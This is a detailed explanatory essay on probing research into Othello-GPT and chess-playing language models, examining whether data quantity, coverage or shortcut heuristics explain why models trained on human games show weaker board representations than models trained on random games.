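# Why models trained on human games show weaker board representations: data quantity, coverage or shortcuts

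## What was found in Othello, and what needs explaining?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that takes in a list of moves from a game of Othello and predicts the next one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to investigate whether language models, in learning to continue sequences, come to represent the process that produced those sequences or only store many correlations between symbols. Researchers disagree about this, and a board game is convenient for studying it because they know exactly what process produces the moves, namely a board and a few rules.

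Li and colleagues trained a championship model on games between human tournament players and a synthetic model on random legal games. Neither model received a picture of the board. The researchers could still reconstruct nearly every square from the synthetic model's internal activity, but their reconstructions from the championship model were noticeably poorer. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, called this a major caveat to the finding because random data of this kind is seldom available outside games. For example, nobody can produce useful computer code by sampling uniformly from a tree of all possible programs.

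### From a game to a list of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares. The game begins with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square and must outflank at least one enemy disc. Enemy discs are outflanked when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All outflanked discs then flip to that colour. A player who has no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

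The flipping makes the board hard to follow from the moves alone. In the labelling that Li and colleagues use, Black may open on C5, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose Black plays C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White then plays C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but the move list, "C5, C6", does not include D5. Later in a game, one move can flip discs in several directions, some of them far from the square played.

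In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a reanalysis of the synthetic model, Nanda points to the further difficulty that a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT and most language models, cannot loop through the moves and update the board after each one, as a programmer would. It must work out the board at every point of the game in parallel, within a fixed number of layers. Nanda considers this much harder than the same job in chess, where a piece never changes colour.

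Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. Their vocabulary had 60 words, one for every square except the four that are full at the start. The network had 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. It represented every move at every layer as a vector of 512 numbers. After the last layer, a simple classifier turned the vector for the latest move into a probability for each of the 60 squares. Training adjusted the weights to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* was the probability the network had given to the move the player actually made next. This is the next-move objective. The network started from random weights and got no rules, lists of legal moves, game results or board layout, so it would have to learn even that C4 is next to B4 from the games.

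The same objective rewards different things on different data. Suppose a position has *k* legal moves and the player picks one at random, each with equal chance. A predictor can reach the lowest possible average penalty, log *k*, only by giving every legal move probability 1/*k* and every other square zero. Predicting random play perfectly therefore requires knowing exactly which moves are legal. On expert games, a predictor minimizes the penalty by matching the experts' habits as closely as possible, and knowing which moves are legal matters only insofar as it helps with that.

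### What Li and colleagues measured

The championship data came from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. Li and colleagues pooled the games and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to validation. The synthetic data consisted of 20 million games for training and 3,796,010 for validation. Li and colleagues describe these games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree (all possible finished games), while Nanda describes each move as a uniform random choice among the legal ones. Neither procedure involves strategy, but they would produce slightly different mixes of games, because the first favours moves that can lead to more finished games. Nanda's description is probably closer to what was done, since the tree is far too large to list.

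Li and colleagues first tested only the networks' output, checking at each step of the validation games whether the move given the highest probability was legal. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time, the championship model 5.17% and the synthetic model 0.01%. Memorised games cannot explain the synthetic model's low error rate, which barely changed when Li and colleagues removed one of the four openings from the training data.

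They looked inside the networks with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a trained network's activations. Here the fact was whether a given square was empty, black or white. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the activations must contain information about the board in some form. That information is the network's board representation, and its legibility is how accurately a simple probe can read it.

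Li and colleagues tried two kinds. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 activations for each of the three possible answers and picks the largest. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways, at the risk of doing some of the work itself. To guard against that risk they also probed a network with random weights. They trained a separate probe at every layer, with these error rates, in per cent of squares:

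| Layer | Linear: untrained | Linear: championship | Linear: synthetic | Nonlinear: untrained | Nonlinear: championship | Nonlinear: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
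| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. A probe on the untrained network does better because even random weights preserve some information about the input moves.

At its best layer, the nonlinear probe misreads 9.4% of squares in the championship model and 1.7% in the synthetic one. On a 64-square board, that is about six wrong squares per position for the championship model and about one for the synthetic model. The probe gets about sixteen wrong on an untrained network. The championship model therefore represents the board much less accurately than the synthetic model, but it does represent much of it. Karvonen's summary, that the technique "only worked" for the model trained on random games, understates this result. An explanation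 has to account for why the championship model's board representation is partial while the synthetic model's is nearly complete.

The two models' probe error rates are close after the first layer, at 12.8% and 11.3%. The synthetic model then improves steadily up to layer 7, while the championship model improves until layer 4 and then gets slightly worse. Random variation in the measurement does not plausibly explain the difference, because Li and colleagues repeated the probing 100 times with different random seeds and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.10 percentage points. But these repetitions do not show how much the result would vary if someone trained the two Othello networks again from scratch.

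The linear probes did badly throughout, with error rates of 23.6% at best for the championship model and 20.4% for the synthetic model. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the representation was nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work when they classify pieces as "my colour" or "opponent's colour" instead of black or white. The linear probe results are therefore a poor guide to how much either model encodes.

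A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses it by editing the activations. They chose a position and a square, altered the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, and let the network complete its prediction. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out as errors. For 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. For 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the network uses its board representation, though the experiment appears to concern the synthetic model, whose board was already easy to read.

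### Which squares the predictions depend on

Li and colleagues also used this editing technique to compare the two models. They took a model's most probable move, changed the represented state of one square, and recorded how far the move's probability fell. Repeating this for every square gives a map of the board, which they call a latent saliency map. A high value on a square means that the prediction depended on what the model represented there.

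In the synthetic model, the high values fall almost entirely on the squares that make the move legal. In the championship model, those squares usually have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, because strong players choose moves based on the whole position, so using the whole position should help a model predict their moves.

The maps cover only example positions, and Li and colleagues give no count over many games. The edits also depend on the probe, which misreads about one square in ten in the championship model, so part of the scatter could come from inaccurate edits. The maps also miss some squares that matter for legality. When a move flips several discs in one line, only the first shows up, because the move stays legal whatever colour the others are. When a move flips discs in two separate lines, an edit that breaks one line leaves the move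 legal because of the other.

Still, the maps rule out the simplest account of the championship model, that it uses only a few squares. Its predictions seem to draw on more of the board than the synthetic model's do, but its board representation is harder to read. These findings are compatible, because a model might predict moves from rough information about many squares, such as which side holds an edge, without representing the exact colour of each disc.

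### Two differences at once

The experiment does not show that human games are worse than random ones for learning the board, because the two datasets differ in size as well as in kind. The championship model trained on 80% of the 140,526 archived games, or about 112,000. The synthetic model trained on 20 million, roughly 178 times as many. At up to 60 moves per game, that is fewer than 7 million moves for the championship model and about 1.2 billion for the synthetic one.

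How players chose their moves also changed, from strategy to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the two datasets as standing for "data quality vs. quantity". The confound was not a problem for their aim, which was to find out whether a board representation could emerge at all. It matters only for explaining why one model has a better board than the other. Because the two models differ in two ways, the 9.4% and the 1.7% are not enough on their own to determine which difference was responsible.

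Three explanations are available, and they disagree about what would happen if somebody could add more human games.

According to the quantity account, the championship model saw too few games. Tracking flips is difficult, and a network may need a very large number of examples to learn to do it reliably. Karvonen started a series of chess experiments from this hypothesis, attributing the poor result to "a lack of data". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also lean toward this account. They retrained seven kinds of language model on differently sized portions of the two Othello datasets and stress that illegal moves became rarer as the data grew. If the quantity account is right, the origin of the games doesn't matter, and training on twenty million championship games should reduce the probe error from 9.4% to about 1.7%. Cutting the synthetic model's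 data to 112,000 games should also make its board about as hard to read as the championship model's.

According to the coverage account, models trained on human games have weaker board representations because the games are too narrow in range, not because there are too few of them. Tournament players know the same openings and avoid the same mistakes, so their games keep returning to a small part of what the rules allow. The games may visit few of the legal positions (low state coverage), or they may visit a position many times but show only a few of its legal moves (low action coverage). For instance, a legal move that gives away a corner may hardly ever occur. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make a related point about chess: a network trained to predict the next move in strong games has no way to tell an illegal move from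 a legal but bad one. For Othello, no one has argued for coverage as clearly as Karvonen has for quantity. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they found that Li's synthetic model recovered more of the game's structure than the championship model. In a parallel experiment with routes through Manhattan, they remark that their best model, which learned from random walks, had seen "many distinct types of traversals", although it had also seen by far the most data. If the coverage account is right, more human games should help only to the extent that they contain new positions or new legal moves. The probe error would fall at first and then level off above that of the synthetic model, and a modest number of unusual games would help more than a large number of ordinary ones.

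According to the shortcut account, the championship model has a weaker board representation because a network can predict human moves fairly well without tracking the whole board. Nanda gave an early version of this account. A full board representation takes up about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, and Nanda suggests that "a bunch of dumb heuristics would be much cheaper" and would do tolerably well, citing the championship model's apparently worse representation in support. An invented example shows how human play weakens the incentive to learn the board. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and a network cannot rule out two other squares that are illegal. If play is random, the network spreads its probability over twelve squares instead of ten, and its average penalty rises by log(12/10), or about 0.18. Now suppose the players choose one of two favourite moves 90% of the time and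 one of the other eight the remaining 10%. If the network has learned the favourites correctly and spreads the last 10% over ten squares instead of eight, its average penalty rises by only 0.1 × log(10/8), or about 0.02, roughly an eighth as much. If this is what happened to the championship model, more games of the same kind would make it better at predicting human players without making its board representation much easier to read.

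That last prediction is not firm, because Nanda also thinks it plausible that a sufficiently large network will build whatever representation removes the last bit of prediction error. In the example, not knowing the board slightly increases that error, so with enough games and capacity, training might eventually eliminate the network's shortcuts. Slow improvement with more human data would therefore count against only the strongest form of the account.

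The three explanations can all be true together, and to some extent one would expect them to be. The habits that make human players predictable also keep their games within a narrow range of positions, and a small collection of games covers fewer positions than a large one, whoever played them. Adding human games therefore increases both quantity and coverage, so if ten times as many championship games brought the probe error down to 5%, the result would fit either explanation. Training the same network in the same way on equal numbers of human and random games would remove the difference in quantity. Any remaining gap would have to come from how the players chose their moves, but this comparison would not separate the effects of coverage and shortcuts.

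## Is the representation weaker, or only harder to read?

People who say that a network has a weak "world model" may mean that the board is hard to read from the network's activations, that the network does not use the board when it predicts a move, or that its moves break the rules. The error rates of 9.4% and 1.7% for the two Othello models measure only how easily a probe can read the board.

A model can make legal moves without representing the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into any of the seven columns with room left, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. A readable board also doesn't guarantee legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models from which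 a probe could read the board almost perfectly, yet an opponent could still lead those models into illegal moves.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Linear probes recovered the synthetic Othello model's board poorly until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. At the best layer, linear probes with the new labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for linear probes with the old labels and 98.7% for nonlinear ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports almost the same figures, rising from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

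The labels matter because the network predicts both players' moves with the same weights. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. A network that records "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply one set of calculations to both sides.

A linear probe with black and white labels cannot read such a record. Suppose the network marks a square with +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then produces +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc produces the opposite. Over a whole game, discs of both colours produce +1 and −1 about equally often, so no weighted sum can separate them. A nonlinear probe can separate them by combining the mark with whose turn it is, and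 Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this. He found the pattern through a single neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves.

The old linear results are broadly consistent with this explanation. Over a full game, the average position has about 34 discs. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be wrong on about 17 of the 64 squares, or 27%. The best linear probe on the championship model was wrong on 23.6%, so if it located the discs correctly, it classified their colours only slightly better than chance.

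The obvious next step is to probe the championship model with the new labels, but no published study appears to have done so. Nanda's work and its follow-ups analyse models trained on random games, as does *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses the model trained on 20 million synthetic games.

Relabelling the squares as "mine" and "yours" would probably not close the gap between the two models. Their error rates, 9.4% for the championship model and 1.7% for the synthetic one, both come from nonlinear probes, which can already allow for whose turn it is. On the synthetic model, switching from a nonlinear probe with the old labels to a linear probe with the new ones cut the error by only about one percentage point, whereas the two models differ by nearly eight. But the championship model may store the board less tidily, in which case the new labels could help it more. If a probe with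 the new labels classified 98% of its squares correctly, that would mean the board was mostly just hard to read, while at 91%, much of the colour information would probably be missing.

### How probe scores can mislead

Researchers usually probe each model on its own kind of game. Balogh and Jelasity, for instance, train each probe on 50,000 games from the model's own training set. This makes scores for human-trained and random-trained models hard to compare, because a probe can predict some squares without information from the network. If tournament players nearly always hold a certain square at move 12, a probe can learn to predict that for every position at move 12.

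Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that some simple set of inputs already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg defines this mainly for a different measure of accuracy, but the idea also applies to the share of squares read correctly. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. Nanda and colleagues provide an estimate of the floor from 60,000 random games, in which always guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. The synthetic model's 98.3% therefore covers about 96% of the distance from floor to ceiling. With the same floor, the championship model's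 90.6% would cover 75%. But human games are more alike than random ones, so their floor is probably higher. If it were, say, 75%, the championship model would cover only 62% of the distance. Probing each model on its own games may therefore make the championship model look better than it is. Probing it on random games would remove that advantage, but would also test it on positions unlike those it learned from.

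An untrained network is not a reliable substitute for such a baseline. Li and colleagues read about 73% of squares correctly from one with a linear probe, while Nanda and colleagues, using a different set-up, report 34% to 37%, well below what guessing achieves.

Empty squares also distort the scores because they are easy to identify in Othello. Each move is recorded as the square it fills, and a filled square never becomes empty again. In the synthetic model, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first set of attention heads. Colours are harder to work out because they depend on all the flips.

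Scoring a probe on all 64 squares can hide errors on discs, because empty squares count too. After 26 moves, the board has 30 discs and 34 empty squares. A probe that finds every empty square but picks colours at random gets about 34 + 15 = 49 squares right, or 77% of the board. After only six moves there are 10 discs, and the same probe gets about 54 + 5 = 59 squares right, or 92%, though it is no better at colours. The probe on the championship model misreads six squares on average after 26 moves. If all six hold discs, it reads 91% of the board correctly but only 80% of the discs. For the synthetic model, with about one wrong square, the figures are 98% and 97%. If most errors do fall on discs, the gap between the models is about twice as wide on discs as in the usual whole-board scores.

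The distortion can be larger in chess, where captures steadily empty the board. Balogh and Jelasity also report a score that excludes empty squares the probe correctly labels as empty. For a model trained on 500,000 human games, the probe reads 90.1% of all squares correctly but scores only 74.7% on this measure. Giving pieces more weight when training the probes helped only a little. The correction hardly matters when a probe is nearly perfect. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report that excluding blank squares and the initial board state lowered a chess probe's score from 0.99 to 0.98. The correction matters most for models that represent the board only partially, such as the championship model.

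### Whether the network uses its board

The best evidence that a network uses its board representation comes from editing experiments like the one by Li and colleagues. They searched step by step for suitable activations, and such a powerful search might push the network into a state it would never normally be in. Nanda and colleagues therefore used a much simpler edit. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, they added a fixed vector, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the activations at each layer.

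On 1,000 positions, this edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues, who counted errors the same way, got a similar 0.12 with their method. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, and this reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding a vector takes almost no computation, so the network itself must be turning the altered board into new moves.

Even this network does not always seem to rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and increasingly often as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. Edits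 to the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside some other method.

All of these edits were made to the synthetic model. The nearest evidence for the championship model comes from Li and colleagues' saliency maps, where changing a square's represented state changed the probability of the predicted move. The championship model therefore uses some board information, but nobody appears to have measured how reliably its moves follow an edited board.

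### Chess models that ignore the probe's board

Balogh and Jelasity reach a more sceptical conclusion from chess. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. The models cover every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. The datasets were:

| Dataset | Source of the moves | Games | Single moves, millions | Average moves per game |
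|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | Random legal moves | 500,000 | 48 | 97 |
| Random-2M | Random legal moves | 2 million | 194 | 97 |
| Random-10M | Random legal moves | 10 million | 969 | 97 |
| Millionbase-500k | High-quality human games | 500,000 | 37 | 75 |
| Stockfish-8M | The chess program Stockfish against other programs | 8 million | 642 | 81 |
| Lichess-16M | Human games from a public website | 16 million | 1,138 | 70 |

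Balogh and Jelasity used four training objectives. The first was ordinary next-move prediction. The second was a legal-set objective, which they applied in two stages because their notation writes a move as a starting square followed by a destination. The model learns to spread its probability evenly over all squares with a movable piece and then, given the starting square, over all the squares that piece can move to. The other two objectives add a "joint probe", a linear output that predicts the board, to each of the first two. The network trains to make this output accurate while it learns to predict moves.

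Balogh and Jelasity tested the models by having each one play Black against an opponent that makes only legal moves but tries to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent always chose the move after which the probe's reading of the board was most wrong. If the model relied on that board, this should have been an effective strategy. Against the next-move model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random and 97% for one that looked ahead for the most likely illegal reply. The first opponent did make the probe's readings much worse, so a failure to do that does not explain its low success rate.

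Making a board easier to read evidently does not make a network use it. For the same 10 million random games, the joint probe raised the stricter piece score from 88% to 100%, but the strongest opponent's attacks still succeeded in 98% of games.

For a given position, Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which changing the activations would alter the probe's error most quickly, and did the same for the error in predicting the move. The two directions were almost perpendicular in all 24 models, with cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. A change that affected the board reading would therefore hardly affect the move. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

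Finally, they checked the illegal moves provoked by the board-confusing opponent against the board the probe had read. Only 19% of these moves would have been legal on the probe's board for the next-move model trained on Lichess games, and 14% for the model trained on 10 million random games. (The paper's table caption and main text define this figure in opposite ways. I use the caption's definition because only that one fits the conclusion.) In most cases, then, the probe's board contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model still played it.

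The experiments differ in ways that could explain why these findings seem to contradict the Othello edits. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, just before activations are turned into move probabilities. A network could use its board representation in the middle layers and stop using it before the last, so what they probed could be a leftover. The Othello results offer some support for this. Nanda found that the synthetic model had computed the board state by layer 4 and used it in layers 5 and 6, and Li's nonlinear probe did worse at the last layer than at the one before.

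Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report that in earlier work on chess models, linear probes succeeded only when pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours". Balogh and Jelasity obtained comparable accuracy with fixed colours, so their labels did not prevent them from reading the board. But the network may not use the version of the board that probes read in white and black to compute its moves.

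The rules of the two games also differ. Othello has one rule for legal moves, and a network that represents the board correctly only needs to apply it. In chess, a player can know where every piece stands and still make an illegal move by overlooking a check or castling when it is not allowed. Moving a piece that could not move and breaking rules of this kind were always among the most common errors that Balogh and Jelasity provoked. A chess network that represents the board correctly may therefore still make illegal moves because it has learned the rules poorly.

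Direct edits are stronger evidence than comparisons of errors and gradients, so the case that the synthetic Othello model uses its board representation still stands. But the chess results show that a high probe score alone cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe recovers. The championship Othello model's probe has an error rate of 9.4%, and some of the board it recovers may likewise play no part in the model's predictions.

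### Testing the moves instead of the activations

Vafa and colleagues look only at which continuations a model allows, without using probes. Two sequences of moves must permit the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same board. They count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01, and a continuation as accepted if every move in it is accepted.

Their compression measure tests whether a model treats the same board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. They simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two games reached by different routes. They give the model the first route and sample 30 complete continuations that it accepts. Then they give it the second route and score it 1 if it accepts every move of those continuations and 0 otherwise. The compression precision is the average score over many boards.

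The distinction measure uses two different boards, A and B, reached after the same number of moves. Vafa and colleagues take the shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B, meaning those in which every move except the last is legal from both boards. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after A and rejects after B. Distinction precision starts with the shortest continuations that the model accepts after A but not after B, and is the share of them that are actually legal from A and illegal from B. They estimate both scores from samples because there are far too many continuations to list.

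They applied the measures to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference is much larger than in the probe results. The championship model does no better than an untrained network on compression, although a probe can read about 90% of the board's squares from it.

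Part of this comes from how the measures work. Both models are tested on boards from random games, which are off-distribution only for the championship model. The 1% probability cutoff also suits the synthetic model better. Nanda found that this model typically gives legal moves a probability of around 14% and illegal ones around 0.002%, with almost nothing near the cutoff. A model of human play should give many legal but terrible moves less than 1%, and the measures then count those moves as rejected, so even a perfect imitator of tournament players with an exact board representation would lose points on distinction.

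The cutoff can greatly affect compression precision. For models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes through Manhattan, precision rose from 0.08 with a cutoff of 0.1 to 0.70 with a cutoff of 0.000001. They report no such comparison for Othello.

A preference for good moves does not explain the championship model's compression score as easily. The best move depends on the board and hardly at all on the order of earlier moves, so a perfect imitator should give the same probabilities after both move orders and pass. The championship model's predictions must therefore also depend on move order. It is hard to say how strongly, because a single disagreement is enough to fail a board. If a board were tested with 30 continuations of 40 moves each, and each move had an independent 1% chance of producing a disagreement, the model would pass only about six times in a million. A move counts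 as a disagreement even if its probability is 1.1% after one order and 0.9% after the other, so a score of 0.00 could come from a model with no usable board representation or from one whose representation is slightly unreliable.

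## Would more human games close the gap?

The quantity account makes a claim about two curves. Let H(*n*) be the percentage of squares that a probe misreads in a network trained on *n* human games, and R(*n*) the percentage for a network trained on *n* random games. For Othello, Li and colleagues measured one point on each curve: H(112,000) = 9.4 and R(20 million) = 1.7. The difference of 7.7 percentage points splits into two parts:

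H(112,000) − R(20 million) = [H(112,000) − R(112,000)] + [R(112,000) − R(20 million)]

The first bracket holds the number of games fixed and changes who played them, while the second keeps the play random and changes the number of games. If the quantity account is right, the two curves are the same, so the first bracket is zero and the second makes up all 7.7 points.

Nobody appears to have published R(112,000), although one training run on a small sample of random games would be enough to measure it. H(20 million) is also missing and is harder to get, because the two archives that Li and colleagues used hold only about 140,000 games. The best substitutes are experiments on chess and checkers, and Othello experiments that counted illegal moves instead of probing for the board state.

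### Equal numbers of chess games

Balogh and Jelasity come closest to a matched comparison. Two of their chess models differ only in the games they learned from, which were 500,000 random games for one and 500,000 high-quality human games from the Millionbase collection for the other. Both networks had the same design and went through their games three times. These are the results for ordinary next-move training, together with those for the larger datasets:

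| Training games | Moves, millions | Legal moves, % | Squares read correctly, % | Piece accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 48.4 | 96.34 | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 500,000 human (Millionbase) | 37.5 | 96.40 | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 2 million random | 193.8 | 99.14 | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 969.1 | 99.86 | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 8 million by chess programs (Stockfish) | 641.5 | 99.77 | 96.4 | 88.6 |
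| 16 million human (Lichess) | 1,138.3 | 99.85 | 97.0 | 91.8 |

Piece accuracy is the stricter score that leaves out correctly identified empty squares.

At 500,000 games, the two models make legal moves equally often, but the probe misreads about six squares per position in the model trained on human games and ten in the model trained on random games. The human dataset also contained 23% fewer moves, because human games are shorter. Interpolating between the 500,000 and 2 million rows, I estimate that the model trained on random games reaches a piece accuracy of 74.7% only at about 1.5 million games. The board is also easier to read in the human-trained model under the other three training objectives that Balogh and Jelasity tried.

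This is the reverse of the Othello result, where the human-trained model had the less readable board. If the chess result carried over to Othello, the first bracket in the equation would be negative, and the difference in size would have to explain more than the whole gap between the championship and synthetic models.

However, this comparison is flawed because each probe was tested on the kind of game its model was trained on, and human positions are easier to guess. In human games, kings tend to castle and many pawns stay on their starting squares for a long time, while random play scatters the pieces. Some of the human-trained model's lead must come from this difference, and Balogh and Jelasity report no baseline that would show how much.

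### Growth with the number of games

Training on more games made the board easier to read from the model, for both random and human games. On random games, piece accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.6% and then 88.1% as the dataset grew from 500,000 games to 10 million. On human games, it rose from 74.7% at 500,000 games to 91.8% at 16 million, cutting errors on pieces by about two-thirds. The largest random and human datasets contain fairly similar numbers of moves, and the board was again easier to read from the model trained on human games.

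These figures are substantial but incomplete evidence that data quantity explains the gap. They do not show whether adding more human games eventually stops helping, because detecting a levelling-off takes at least three data points and there are only two. The two points also come from different populations of players, because anyone can play on Lichess.

A larger dataset also meant more training. Balogh and Jelasity updated the weights once for every 512 games and went through each dataset three times, so they updated the models trained on 500,000 games about 2,900 times and the Lichess model about 95,000 times. A network can fail to learn the board because it has seen too few different games or because training stopped too early. Training the 500,000-game models for thirty times as many passes would have distinguished between these explanations.

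Some older results suggest that a fairly small number of human games can be enough for a model to learn part of the board state. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained networks on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 Millionbase games. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, and put a letter for the piece type before a random fraction of the training moves. This let them test a trained network without probes, by giving it a game with no piece letters, adding "N" for knight, and checking whether it answered with a square from which a knight could legally move.

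With 200,000 training games, the network always gave a legal starting square on 1,000 test positions from 51 to 100 moves into the game. With the smaller training sets, it sometimes failed. This result is notable for the quantity account because 200,000 games is less than twice the size of the Othello championship set. But the test is easier than reading a whole board. The network has to find only one square, and if the piece to move is a knight, for example, the square of any knight that can move is correct. The letters in the training data also directly identified the pieces on some squares.

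Toshniwal and colleagues measured how well each network predicted human moves by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would be as hard to predict. Without letters in training, perplexity was 23.6 after 15,000 games, 11.6 after 50,000 and 7.7 after 200,000. With letters, it was 15.9, 10.4 and 7.4, although the test games contained none. The letters help networks track pieces, and they lowered perplexity much more at 15,000 games than at 200,000. This fits the view that networks trained on few games predict badly partly because they track the pieces poorly, and that more games fix this.

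### Karvonen's chess networks

Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship model had lacked data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, he followed this up with chess, because billions of human games are available online. He took 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times the number of human Othello games.

Karvonen trained two networks to predict the next character in games written in the usual chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. He then trained linear probes to classify each square into one of 13 states, with separate probes for White's and Black's turns so that he could use the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked in Othello. The probes got 99.1% of squares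 right in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks of the same shapes.

The probe's error rate is 0.9% for this model, which was trained only on human games, compared with 1.7% for the synthetic Othello model. Human play therefore does not in itself prevent a network from forming a readable board. However, a reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's earlier account of the work, pointed out that the probe reads whole boards less reliably than the figures for single squares suggest. If errors were independent, a probe that read 99.1% of squares correctly would read only 56% of positions without a mistake, and one that read 99.6% correctly would read 77%.

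Karvonen also tested whether the networks used the board. For each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move and erased it by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The list of moves stayed as it was. He then drew five moves from the network and checked them against a board without the piece:

| Network | Legal on the altered board, no edit, % | Legal on the altered board, with edit, % |
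|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 |

The edits were imperfect. In one example, erasing a pawn also made the network's representation of the other pawns less clear. Tuning the strength of the edit separately for each move raised the success rate to about 98%. Even without this tuning, the edits are strong evidence that a network trained only on human games can use its board representation. Nobody has shown this for the championship Othello model.

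The result also bears on the sceptical findings of Balogh and Jelasity, one of whose models learned from the same collection of Lichess games. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer network, the success rate peaked at 85.5% in the middle of the network and was 42.5% at the last layer, hardly better than with no edit. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where this evidence suggests the board representation no longer affects the move. Their probe also read fewer squares correctly than Karvonen's, 97.0% against 99.1%, although their network had more than three times as many parameters. The studies also used different layers and labels, and Karvonen trained for about nine passes through the data instead of three. Such choices evidently shift a probe's score by a couple of points, so small differences between studies are weak evidence about the effect of the games.

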